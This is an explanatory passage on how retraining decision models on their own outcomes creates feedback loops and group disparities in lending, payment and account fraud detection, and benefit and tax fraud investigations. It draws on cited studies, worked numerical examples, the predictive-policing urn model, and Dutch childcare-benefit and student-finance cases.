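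These figures allow a rough estimate of the loop's gain. In Mexico, each extra point of interest raised default by about 0.08 points. Suppose a model overestimates a group's risk by one point and the lender responds by adding two points of interest. Default in the group rises by about 0.17 points, so 17% of the error carries into the next round, and the error shrinks with each retraining. The error would grow only if the lender added more than 12 points of interest for every extra point of predicted default. This calculation assumes the effect is proportional and applies only to this card, but it suggests that price alone rarely makes the error grow.

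The timing of retraining can matter too. The Mexican bank also doubled the minimum monthly payment for some cardholders, which raised default by 0.8 points during the experiment but lowered it by 1 point afterwards, possibly because these borrowers had paid off more debt. A model trained on data from the first period would estimate the opposite effect of a higher minimum payment from one trained on the second.

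### When the credit score itself changes

Lenders use credit scores to decide whether to lend, what price to charge and what credit limit to set, so an error in a score can affect a borrower in several ways at once.

In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca (2026) measured this combined effect in the United States. When someone applies for credit, the lender's inquiry can lower their score, but under one scoring rule several inquiries within 14 days count as one. People with inquiries just inside this window and people with inquiries just outside it have similar credit reports but different scores. An extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. It had no effect on default among people with no past negative marks, but it raised default by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people who had them. In this group, at least 13% of the relationship between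 scores and default was self-fulfilling.

This is the most direct evidence that the loop operates in a real credit market. It also suggests how a gap between groups could grow. If one group has more people with past negative marks, the same small drop in everyone's score will cause more new defaults in that group.

Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate* describes a second study that found an effect in the same direction. The study used a regulatory change in March 2020 that gave different scores to borrowers with similar risk in an online lending market. A score one standard deviation higher reduced default over the following year by 76%. One standard deviation is a far larger change than five points. The regulatory change also came at the start of the pandemic, so the size of the effect may not apply to ordinary years.

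How a lender tests its score determines whether it notices the harm. One test measures how close the predicted risks come to what happens. Another, the area under the curve (AUC), is a standard measure in credit scoring and shows how well the score separates people who default from people who repay. Duarte and Fonseca show that a scorer aiming for accurate forecasts has a reason to limit self-fulfilling defaults, but one aiming for separation does not. If low scores push people into default, the score separates the two groups better.

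### When extra approvals help or harm a group

Approving more people from a disadvantaged group seems an obvious remedy, but a loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how one round of lending changes a group's average credit score. In their simulations, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting. If ρ (rho) is the chance of repayment, the expected change in score is:

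change = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

This is zero when ρ is two-thirds, so on average a loan helps people whose chance of repaying is higher than that and hurts those whose chance is lower. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the bank profits only when ρ is above 80%. Borrowers with a chance between 67% and 80% would therefore gain on average from loans that lose the bank money.

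Suppose a group has 100 members: 20 with a 90% chance of repaying, 30 with a 70% chance and 50 with a 50% chance. The bank earns $100 on each repaid loan, loses $400 on each default and approves the safest applicants first.

| Loans to the group | Riskiest borrower's chance of repaying | Average change in the group's score | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +10.5 | $1,000 |
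| 50 | 70% | +12.8 | −$500 |
| 84 | 50% | 0 | −$5,600 |
| 100 | 50% | −6 | −$8,000 |

A bank that only wants profit stops at 20 loans, which raises the group's average score less than 50 loans would. A rule requiring equal approval rates for two groups can lead the bank to make well over 50. If the other group is much larger and mostly creditworthy, the bank loses less by lending too freely to the small, disadvantaged group than by turning away profitable customers in the large one. The risk of such overlending grows as the disadvantaged group gets smaller.

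A lender that stops at 20 loans can still widen the gap between the two groups' average scores. If 60 of every 100 people in the other group have a 90% chance of repaying, lending to them raises that group's average score by 31.5 points. Both averages rise, but the gap grows by 21 points.

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times that profit, the bank lent so cautiously that the same rule did not lower the average. A different rule, which equalises approval rates among people who would repay, did not lower the average in either case, though the researchers prove that it can under other conditions. Fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, because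 it is refusing people who would benefit from a loan.

The scores are real, but the 75-point gain and 150-point loss are assumptions. The model also covers only one round and assumes that a refusal does no harm. The paper acknowledges that a refused application can slightly lower a score, and Duarte and Fonseca's results suggest that even a slight drop matters to people with past negative marks.

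Later researchers tried to estimate the delayed effects from data. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a common approach in which algorithms first learn from past decisions and then use importance sampling, which reweights observed outcomes to estimate what a different policy would have caused. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, added a statistical guarantee that their algorithm will keep the probability of returning a model with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user sets. A lender still needs records of what happened to people after similar decisions, and it has few of these for the kinds of applicants it has always refused.

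### Risk limits and the subprime trap

A bank can refuse to lend to a group even when it expects the loans to be profitable. Bouyamourn and Tolbert, in *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*, propose that limits on risk are one reason. They begin with 431,551 US applications for conventional home purchase mortgages in 2024, all from single applicants recorded as Black or white.

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
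|---|---|---|
| Income missing from the record | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Refused, with complete data | 26.1% | 9.8% |
| Refused, with income missing | 57.6% | 23.1% |
| Interest above the best market rates, with complete data | 0.85 points | 0.62 points |
| Interest above the best market rates, with income missing | 1.12 points | 0.74 points |

Applicants of every race are refused more often when their data is incomplete, and the difference is larger for Black applicants. But few records lack an income, and the racial gap in refusals is 16 points even among applicants with complete data, so missing incomes explain little of it. The comparison has no repayment data, so it can't show whether the refused applicants were equally creditworthy. The researchers call it descriptive and use it to motivate a theoretical model.

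In the model, a bank must keep the probability of a large loss below a fixed limit, a rule known as Value-at-Risk. Suppose the bank expects to earn $5 on every $100 it lends to either of two groups, and the rule allows at most a 5% chance of losing more than $20. If returns follow a normal distribution, the bank can accept a standard deviation of up to about $15. The true standard deviation is $12 for both groups, and the bank estimates it correctly for the majority. The minority's credit files contain less information, so the bank estimates $18 for that group.

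The bank therefore refuses the minority group, although it expects the same average profit from both groups. Because it makes no loans to the minority group, it sees no repayments that could correct its estimate, so it refuses the group again in the next round. A subprime lender can serve the group because its higher rates help offset its losses. Without competition, it charges the most that borrowers will accept.

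A temporary subsidy can end the trap. In the example, about $4.60 for every $100 lent would bring the mainstream bank within its limit. As borrowers repay, the bank's estimate falls towards $12, and the subsidy shrinks, ending when the estimate reaches about $15. Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that the subsidy ends after a finite time and that competition then removes the subprime lender's premium, though they don't say how long the subsidy lasts. They suggest that existing US programmes, such as federal mortgage insurance, could provide this kind of support.

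The proof assumes that the minority group really is safe enough for the bank. If it were not, the subsidy might never end. The model also assumes that each bank sees only its own borrowers' repayments. Credit bureaus, which collect repayment records from many lenders, should weaken the trap wherever subprime lenders report to them. But the model also assumes that higher rates don't affect repayment. If they caused some defaults, the subprime loans would make the group look riskier than it was at the start.

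In an extension, the mainstream bank lends to minority applicants with complete credit files, while those with incomplete files remain trapped. An auditor who looked only at the group's overall approval rate could see an improvement and miss the people still shut out.

### When lenders make the same mistakes

An applicant can recover from one lender's mistake by applying to another, provided the second lender judges differently. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only one good applicant in 1,000. If they all misjudge the same people, all three refuse 100 in 1,000, although each lender is as accurate as before.

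*Credit Scores* (2024) compares a widely used US credit score with a machine-learning model of default and finds that the score misclassifies many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Lenders that rely on this score will tend to misjudge the same people.

*Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2025) models a credit market in which some borrowers are harder to assess than others and lenders can pay for better screening. If a skilled lender misjudges a borrower, every less skilled lender makes the same mistake. Borrowers apply to the cheapest lenders first and move on to more expensive ones after each refusal.

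The market then divides into three parts. Traditional lenders with basic screening offer low rates to people who are easy to assess. More skilled lenders find good borrowers among the rest, but charge more to cover the cost of screening. The remaining borrowers go to lenders that don't screen and charge very high rates to everyone, because many of their customers will default. A good borrower whom all the screening lenders misjudge pays the same rate as a bad one.

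In October 2026 the three economists published a working paper comparing overlapping mistakes with independent ones, holding each lender's accuracy constant. *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that independent mistakes produce a smoother range of rates. Overlapping mistakes can raise the average rate borrowers pay, even if lenders with a given level of screening skill charge less, because more lending moves to expensive lenders. Everyone still gets credit in the basic model, so the harm appears in prices, and comparing approval rates would miss it.

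Better technology can help or hurt borrowers in the most expensive part of the market. When hard-to-assess borrowers become cheaper to screen, skilled lenders can take some of them on, and the competition lowers rates for the rest. If data sharing mainly lowers the cost of screening easier borrowers, those who are hardest to assess may pay more. These results are theoretical, and neither version of the paper measures how much real lenders' mistakes overlap.

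### Real improvement and gaming

Borrowers also respond to the score, either by becoming more likely to repay or by gaming it, which changes the model's inputs but not their likelihood of repaying. Default rates can help distinguish the two. Suppose people with a score of 620 default 20% of the time and people with 680 default 10% of the time. If a group moves from 620 to 680, a fall in its default rate to 10% suggests real improvement, while a rate still at 20% suggests gaming. The test is imperfect because a higher score can bring cheaper credit, which makes repayment easier even for borrowers who gamed the score.

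Borrowers' behaviour can really improve. In a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* found that telling people they could see their FICO score, a widely used US credit score, reduced late payments and raised scores. The evidence is less encouraging for credit builder loans, which are meant to help people establish a record of repayment. In a randomised trial, *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* found that these loans had no effect on scores on average. People without existing loans did better, while those who already had debts did worse.

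Language models make it easy to improve an application without changing the borrower. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) uses loan requests from 2007 and 2008 on Prosper, a US website where individuals lent money to each other. Borrowers described themselves and their plans, which gave lenders clues about who would repay. ChatGPT rewrote these descriptions, and a model of the lenders' past decisions predicted how lenders would have responded to the new versions.

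The rewritten descriptions were more polished and more alike, so they revealed less about each borrower. If lenders had continued to decide as before, their rate of wrong approvals would have more than doubled, rising by 8.31 percentage points, and their return would have fallen from 23.9% to 14.5%. Retraining on the rewritten applications raised the return to 20.6%, partly because the lenders relied more on financial data. Prosper no longer uses such descriptions, and the borrowers in the study never had ChatGPT, so the result is a simulation of what a lender that reads free text might face.

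Lenders can also game a credit score. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015), by Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig, examines US subprime mortgages during the growth of securitisation, in which lenders sell their loans to investors. Investors priced the loans largely on recorded facts such as the credit score, so lenders had less reason to find out other things, such as whether an applicant's job was secure. Lenders approved applicants whom a careful loan officer would once have refused, and more borrowers defaulted at any given score. A model fitted to pre-boom loans underestimated later defaults, particularly among borrowers for whom the unrecorded information mattered most.

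Retraining on the newer loans would correct the average forecast, but it would not recover the information lenders had stopped collecting. More recent evidence also suggests this information is valuable. *Screen More, Sell Later* (Adelino, Wei and Zhao, 2026) measures how carefully a US lender screened a borrower by how long it spent processing the mortgage. Loans that took longer to process were less likely to default, even though lenders spent more time on loans that looked riskier on paper.

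## Payment and account fraud: blocked customers and missed fraud

If a bank labels blocked customers as fraudsters, its next model learns to block people similar to the honest customers who were blocked. Missed fraud also affects later models, because the bank records it as legitimate until somebody reports it, which may take months or never happen. A model retrained before then learns to let similar fraud through.

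### From decisions to labels

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications for new accounts, 1% of them from fraudsters using stolen or invented identities. Its model catches 60% of the fraud and has a false positive rate of 5%. This is the usual limit because blocked customers may take their business elsewhere.

| Applicant | Decision | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | Blocked | 4,950 | "Fraud", if the bank stores every block as fraud |
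| Fraudster | Blocked | 600 | "Fraud" |
| Fraudster | Accepted | 400 | "Legitimate" until someone reports the fraud |
| Innocent | Accepted | 94,050 | "Legitimate" |

If the bank records every block as fraud and all the missed cases eventually surface, it will have 5,950 fraud labels, 83% of them attached to innocent people. The recorded fraud rate will be almost 6%, about six times the true rate.

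These labels also distort the test of the next model. The bank sets that model's threshold so that it flags 5% of the people labeled legitimate in recent records, but that group no longer includes the 4,950 innocent applicants who were blocked. If the new model flags the same kinds of people again, they count as caught fraudsters in the test. The bank can then flag another 5% of the remaining 94,050 without appearing to exceed its limit. In a similar month it would block about 9,650 of 99,000 innocent applicants, a true false positive rate of 9.75%, while its test showed 5%.

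If every new model blocks all the innocent people its predecessor blocked, plus 5% of the rest, the real share of innocent people blocked by the nth model is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That gives 14% for the third model and 19% for the fourth. The share follows the same equation as the gap between groups, with a gain of 0.95 and 5 points added each round, so it would approach 100%. Real models may not repeat every mistake. The bank could also notice the problem without correct labels, because the share of all applications it blocks would rise from 5.6% to about 10% after one retraining.

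### Four rounds on real applications

Pombal and colleagues, from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested what happens when a bank reuses its flags as fraud labels, which they describe as common practice. They used more than 500,000 applications made through a large bank's website over eight months. They trained the first model on the first three months, used the fourth to choose the best version and set its threshold, and tested it on the fifth. They then repeated the process three times, each time adding the next month to the training data and moving the selection and test months forward by one.

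A poster by Pombal and colleagues describes an experiment in which the first model had correct labels. For later rounds, the researchers labelled as fraud every application the previous model had flagged, along with all the fraud it had missed. Wrong labels entered the validation data in the second round and the training data in the third.

The false positive rate on the validation data stayed at 5%. Measured against the correct labels, the rate for older applicants rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. The paper gives 15% for younger applicants in both rounds, which contradicts its statement that the rates rose threefold. Starting rates of 8% and 15% would also be hard to reconcile with the overall target of 5%, because the labels in the first round were correct. The first-round figure for younger applicants is probably a misprint for 5%. If so, the gap between the groups grew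 from about 3 percentage points to 15.

The arithmetic above could account for much of this growth. If the first model wrongly flags 8% of innocent people in one group and 5% in the other, and each new model repeats its predecessor's mistakes and flags the same share of the remaining innocent people, the fourth model wrongly flags 28% of the first group and 19% of the second. The gap grows from 3 points to 10 even though neither group's behavior changes.

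Setting a separate threshold for each age group did not solve the problem. The thresholds gave both groups the same false positive rate on the validation data, but because the validation labels were wrong, the real rates still tended to diverge. Discarding older training data, which companies often do to save storage and computing costs, seemed to bring the believed and real false positive rates closer together, but it widened the gap between the groups.

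The applications and original fraud labels are real, but the retraining is simulated, with flags set by the researchers' models rather than the bank's. If the bank had blocked some of these applications, even their "correct" labels could be wrong. The researchers did not run a comparison that used correct labels in every round, so month-to-month changes in the applicants may explain part of the increase. They also assumed that all missed fraud is later discovered, so the experiment covers only wrongly blocked customers.

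Wrong labels can narrow the gap in error rates between groups as well as widen it. Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, added artificial group memberships to the same kind of bank data. When they relabelled innocent members of one group as fraudsters until its recorded fraud rate was twice the other's, models wrongly flagged that group more often. In another test, one group really had twice the fraud rate, and the researchers relabelled some of its fraud as legitimate until the recorded rates matched. The models' error rates were then roughly equal across the two groups. An auditor therefore needs to know which labels are wrong in each group, as well as how many.

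There is less evidence about differences between groups for payments. Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024) describe *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* as the first bias audit of such models, and they used only synthetic public data. They found that some differences between men and women were visible only in relative terms. If a model wrongly flags 0.1% of one group's payments and 0.2% of the other's, the gap is only 0.1 percentage points, but the second group has twice as many false alarms per payment. They did not follow a model through retraining, so their results can't show whether such gaps grow.

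### Leaving blocked payments out

A company can avoid recording innocent customers as fraudsters by training only on the payments it approved. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* that essentially all supervised fraud models do this. Pombal and colleagues describe a different practice, perhaps because one team works on payments and the other on account applications. A reviewer should find out which practice a system follows.

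Training only on approved cases creates a different problem. In the example above, the next model's training data would include the 400 frauds that the old model missed but none of the 600 it caught. The next model might therefore be worse at recognising the fraud that the old one stopped.

Qu and colleagues at the online marketplace eBay tried to learn from blocked payments without treating them all as fraud. Their training data for February 2026 contained about 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked payments whose outcomes were unknown. They used reinforcement learning, which gives a model a numerical reward for each decision. For approved payments, the reward depended on whether the payment proved fraudulent. For blocked payments, it depended mainly on a newer risk score, and the model was rewarded for blocking payments with high scores and letting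 through those with low scores. A large language model wrote the code that calculated the rewards.

The researchers tested the resulting model on payments from April to July 2026. With thresholds set to catch 80% of fraud by value, 55% of the money it blocked was fraudulent, compared with 47% for the production model. These figures can only be calculated for payments with known outcomes, so they don't show how many of the previously blocked buyers were innocent.

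The reward code also shows how an old bias might survive. The researchers' instructions described buyers returning after a long absence as historically over-blocked, yet the code rewarded blocking them above a risk score of 0.50, compared with 0.70 for established, regular buyers. A fixed bonus for blocking at the first of two checkpoints could favour blocking even below those scores. The thresholds came from fraud rates among approved payments, and returning buyers may really be riskier, but the paper doesn't report how often the final model wrongly blocked each kind of buyer. Qu and colleagues warn that their method can pass on the old system's bias if that system blocked people for reasons the newer scores don't capture.

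Tests of other deployed systems also leave out blocked payments, just as lenders' tests often leave out refused applicants. *SR-Fraud* (2026), for example, tests a fraud detector on 16,140 payments that earlier checks in a production system had allowed, 813 of them fraudulent.

### Fraud that surfaces late or never

Labels for approved payments depend on someone noticing the fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that, in a real card system, only 1% of defrauded cards had been blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, though most were blocked within a week to ten days. Final confirmation can take longer. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a range of 30 to 180 days for decisions that depend on investigations or chargebacks (reversals of disputed card payments).

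If a company retrains its fraud model before most victims of a new kind of fraud have reported it, the model can learn to treat that fraud as safe. Suppose 500 recent payments follow an unusual pattern and 100 of them are fraudulent, but victims have reported only 20. The fraud rate in the training data is 4%, but the true rate is 20%. The retrained model gives these payments low risk scores, so more of this fraud gets through. Late reports can eventually correct the error, but fraud that nobody reports stays labelled as legitimate. Waiting longer before retraining gives more accurate labels, but they describe older fraud.

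*Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026), a Mastercard paper, uses invented numbers to illustrate how labels can disappear. Its example starts with a million payments, 10,000 of them fraudulent.

| What happens to the label | Fraud cases lost | Fraud cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The payment is declined, so its outcome stays unknown | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Nobody reports the fraud | 2,000 | 4,000 |
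| The report arrives after training | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| The recorded label is wrong | About 200 | About 2,300 |

The fraud rate in the data is then about 0.24%, when the true rate is 1%. A bank can thus greatly overestimate fraud if it records every blocked payment as fraud, or greatly underestimate it if it drops blocked payments and waits for reports. The fraud cases left in the data are also unrepresentative, because most involve fraud that is easy to notice and banks that report promptly.

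Dhama proposes giving more weight to the kinds of cases whose labels are likely to go missing. If a quarter of a certain type of fraud normally reaches the training data, each recorded case can count as four. This requires good estimates of how often labels go missing, and the weights become unstable when almost no labels are recorded. If a system blocks every payment of a certain type, there are no outcomes to reweight.

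A fraud report may not identify the fraudulent payments precisely either. Cash App's *Using Natural Language Processing to Reduce Account Takeovers* describes customers who keep using their accounts without noticing that someone else has access. The disputed period then contains both genuine and fraudulent payments, and the company may mislabel either kind.

Late labels can also make a fraud detector seem less accurate than it is. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a detection method flagged some accounts that were not yet on the platform's list of known fraudsters. Many were banned only under later fraud cases. An evaluation on the day of the alert would have counted these correct detections as false positives.

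### When fraudsters adapt

Fraudsters have a reason to change their methods when a model succeeds in catching them. Pombal and colleagues describe fraudsters who impersonate older people, because banks offer older people more credit, but use fake email addresses to apply. A model can learn to treat a suspicious address as a strong sign of fraud among supposedly older applicants. Once fraudsters switch to convincing addresses, that sign stops working, mainly in that age group.

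In a second experiment, Pombal and colleagues tested the effect of such a change by adding an artificial group label and two artificial features to the bank's data. The features made fraud easier to detect in one group during training but no longer helped in the later test period, as if that group's fraudsters had adapted. The researchers trained 50 models and compared them with models tested without the change and with models that never had the extra features.

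The change made the best models less accurate and increased the difference between the groups' false positive rates. These models had relied so heavily on the two artificial features that they had not learned some useful patterns in the bank's own data, and they did worse than models trained without those features. The models that performed best before the change were neither the most accurate nor the fairest afterwards, so a bank that chose a model based on past performance could choose a poor one.

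The researchers chose how the fraudsters would react, and a weaker or stronger reaction would have changed the result. They also did not retrain the models afterwards, so the experiment tests the damage from one adaptation, not from repeated adaptation by both sides. In their companion study, Pombal and colleagues found that when fraud was harder to detect in one group, models wrongly flagged more of that group's innocent members and missed more of its fraud. Removing group membership from the models' inputs widened the difference in false positives between groups.

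When fraud is reported late, fraudsters have more time to use a method before a retrained model can recognise it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that fraudsters use this time to make fraudulent payments resemble ordinary ones. Dhama adds that they could concentrate on the banks or types of payment where labels take longest to arrive. The training data would then be least complete where fraud was growing fastest.

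### When investigators see only the top alerts

Investigators can provide labels much sooner than victims' reports do, and they can clear innocent customers whom a model has flagged. But they can label only a small share of payments, 0.1% to 0.2% according to Kadam (2024) in *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation*. Interventions also inconvenience legitimate users, and *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) reports that the payment company Ant International intervenes on just 0.5% of traffic for this reason.

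Suppose a team can investigate the 100 highest-scoring payments out of 100,000 each day. If a new kind of fraud ranks around 5,000th, no investigator sees it. The team's labels make the model more accurate on the kinds of payments it already scores highly, but its errors on other payments can persist until victims report the fraud.

Researchers have known about this problem for years. Tran (2022), in *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues*, summarises work by Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues on card systems in which investigators label only the alerts, other labels arrive late, and some customers rarely check their statements. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses one model trained on recent investigations and another trained on older payments whose labels have had time to arrive. It combines their scores:

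score = w × investigation model + (1 − w) × delayed-label model

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. A high value helps the system react quickly to fraud that investigators have just found, while a low value gives more influence to the broader but older data. Keeping the models separate prevents the many old labels from outweighing the few new ones, but neither model learns promptly about fraud that ranks too low to be investigated.

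Random selection can fill this gap. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied insurers that investigate only the claims with the highest predicted risk. In their simulations, this policy could prevent a model from ever learning the true relationship between a claim's features and fraud, however many claims the insurer investigated. They also simulated an insurer that chose claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted risk. A claim with a 10% predicted risk was five times as likely to be investigated as one with 2%, but either could be chosen. Under this policy, the model appeared to learn the correct relationship.

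Kadam tested expert labels on 1.25 million real transactions from clients of the payments company Vesta. The labels raised the models' AUC by an average of 7.2%. But during testing the experts received random samples of both fraudulent and legitimate transactions, so the result doesn't show what labelling only the top alerts would achieve. Some of the simpler models had an AUC below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing, and this makes the average gain hard to interpret.

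Kadam then spread each expert's fraud mark to transactions that shared details such as a phone number or email address. For example, a transaction marked 100 could add 40 points to another one if their link had half the maximum strength and their similarity was 0.8. Spreading the marks raised the AUC by a further 2.2% on average. But if an expert wrongly marked a customer as fraudulent, the fraud scores of other people who shared that customer's address or device would also rise.

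A bank also needs recent random checks to know whether its automatic decisions are still safe. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that data with no recent labels can't show this without some assumption about how risk changes. The same records would be consistent with all of today's automatic decisions being right or all of them being wrong. Deng's method therefore takes the highest error rate compatible with past random audits and adds an allowance for their age. Suppose a bank accepts at most 2% fraud among automatically approved payments, its audits show a rate of no more than 1.2%, and it allows for an increase of 0.1 percentage points a week. When the audits are five weeks old, the upper limit on fraud is 1.7%, so automatic approval can continue. After nine weeks it is 2.1%, and the payments go to human reviewers.

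Deng tested the method on three public datasets with simulated audits. When the method made no allowance for changes in risk over time, it automated between 67% and 84% of decisions. Too few audits delayed automation because evidence accumulated slowly, while too many eventually took more of investigators' time than automation saved.

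## Benefit and tax fraud: choosing whom to investigate

Benefit agencies and tax offices can check only a small share of the claims and returns they receive. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited 1% of individual tax returns in 2010 and 0.5% in 2016, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). The fraud an agency finds therefore depends partly on where it looks, and a model trained on those findings can keep selecting the same groups for investigation.

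### Why an agency finds fraud where it looks

Suppose an agency pays benefits to two groups of 10,000 people, and 10% of each group commit fraud. In the past, 60% of the fraud it found was in group A and 40% in group B, perhaps because a former manager distrusted group A. The agency can carry out 1,000 investigations a year, picks people at random within each group and always recognises fraud when it investigates.

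If it divides the investigations in proportion to past findings, it investigates 600 people in group A and finds 60 frauds, and investigates 400 in group B and finds 40. The findings are still split 60:40, so next year's investigations will be split the same way, and the records seem to confirm the manager's view.

Agencies often concentrate their effort more than this, because they start with the cases a model ranks highest. A simple version of such a rule divides investigations in proportion to the square of each group's past findings. Group A's share is then 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%. Repeating the calculation on each year's new findings gives 84% and then 96%. A rule that spreads effort more evenly, such as one based on the square root, narrows the gap between the groups each year.

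| Investigations follow | Group A's share at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of past findings | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| Past findings in proportion | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The square of past findings | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

Under the squared rule, group A's lead over an even split grows from 10 percentage points to 19 in the first round, a gain factor of about 1.9. Keeping older findings in the data slows this growth. If the agency adds each round's findings to an equally large stock of old ones, group A's share is 69%, 77% and 83% in successive rounds.

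The loop also depends on how the agency uses investigations that find nothing. In the first year of the proportional example, the same 1,000 investigations support three different conclusions:

| What the model learns from | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The number of frauds found | 60 | 40 |
| Everyone, with uninvestigated people counted as honest | 0.6% fraudulent | 0.4% fraudulent |
| Only the people investigated | 10% fraudulent | 10% fraudulent |

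A model that learns only from investigated people estimates each group's risk correctly here, and the loop stops, because the agency chose people at random within each group. If the agency investigated people in group B only after a strong tip, it might find fraud in 40% of those cases, and the model would wrongly rate group B as riskier.

### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this kind of loop mathematically. Its model has one police officer and two areas. An urn contains red balls for crimes recorded in the first area and black balls for crimes recorded in the second. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer also adds a new ball of the same colour.

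The basic version makes four assumptions:

- The officer chooses an area by chance, in proportion to the crimes recorded there.
- The records contain only a count of crimes, so visits that find nothing leave no trace.
- Crimes enter the records only if the officer finds them.
- The officer finds crime at its true rate in each area.

The model still goes wrong, even though the last assumption helps it by ruling out officers who search harder in one area than in the other.

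When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of the officer's visits that goes to each area settles at a level that depends on the starting records and on luck in the early rounds. The first area's final share is a random draw from a beta distribution, with the starting numbers of red and black balls as its two parameters. With six red balls and four black ones, the first area usually ends up with between 45% and 75% of visits. With 60 and 40, the range narrows to 55% to 65%. A longer biased history therefore makes the bias more stable, and further visits never show that the areas have the same crime rate.

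When the crime rates differ even slightly, the model eventually sends every visit to the area with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%, where visits in proportion to the true rates would be split about 48% to 52%. But if each area starts with 100 recorded crimes, the same equations imply that, ignoring chance, the second area reaches a 60% share only after about 134,000 visits. An agency that investigates only its highest-ranked cases can reach an extreme split far sooner, as the squared rule did in three rounds.

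The feedback loop also runs faster when the difference between areas is larger or old records are dropped sooner. In one simulation based on estimated drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, each recorded crime had a 1% chance per day of being dropped from the data. The area with more drug use should have received 56.7% of police visits, but within 1,000 days it was receiving all of them.

Crimes that residents report can enter the records without a visit, which weakens the loop. If the true crime rates in two areas are 10% and 11%, the researchers' formula gives the second area 53.6% of visits, close to the correct 52.4%, when reported and discovered crimes have equal weight. If reports have only a tenth of the weight of discovered crimes, the second area's share is about 62%. These figures assume that people report crime at its true rate in both areas.

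The proposed correction gives less weight to crimes the police find in places they visit often. If they go to one of two areas 90% of the time, the system randomly discards 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other. In the benefits example, the agency would keep 40% of group A's 60 findings and 60% of group B's 40, leaving 24 from each. The urn then converges on the true ratio of crime rates. The correction also worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing system, although the predictions remained noisy.

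An equivalent method keeps every finding and divides it by the probability of a visit. Like Dhama's weights for missing fraud labels, neither method can help with a group that the agency never investigates. Ensign and colleagues also warn that the correction may fail if discovered and reported crime don't follow the true rates.

### From patrols to claims and tax returns

Benefit and tax agencies face the same central problem, because they use the findings of past investigations to choose new ones. Tips from the public and mismatches with employers' or banks' records can serve the same purpose as residents' reports, as long as they reach the agency independently of the model.

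Other parts of the urn model fit less well. The officer in the model chooses between two areas, whereas agencies use many features to choose individual claims. Two groups with the same fraud rate may therefore receive very different scores because one has more irregular incomes or shared addresses. Agencies also usually know which investigations found nothing. A model trained on both successful and unsuccessful investigations is less prone to the urn model's runaway feedback, although it still has no data on the kinds of people the agency doesn't investigate.

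The way a case is investigated can affect how it is labelled. The IRS conducts about 70% of its audits by mail, and if a taxpayer doesn't reply in time, it generally disallows the item. Someone whose claim was valid but who didn't understand the letter can therefore be recorded as having claimed too much. If a later model treats these cases as proven errors, it will rate similar people as risky partly because they have trouble answering letters.

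Showing that a feedback loop increased bias requires evidence that a model learned from cases it had selected and that this widened the gap between groups. The best-known scandals over benefit and tax models rarely provide evidence of both.

### Four Dutch systems

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications staff should check. Its use was part of a wider scandal that brought down the government in 2021. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model had unlawfully used whether applicants held Dutch nationality. Amnesty International described the model as self-learning in a 2021 report, so a feedback loop is plausible. The regulator's finding about this input establishes discrimination, but it does not show whether the gap between Dutch and other applicants grew from one version of the model to the next.

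The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a simpler system to check whether students who received the higher grant for living away from home really did so. Between 2012 and 2023 its risk profile scored students on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. In 2024 the consultancy PwC found that DUO had checked students with a migration background more often than others. Staff had written the scoring rules themselves, so no model was trained on the findings, but fixed rules can produce the same gap every year without a feedback loop.

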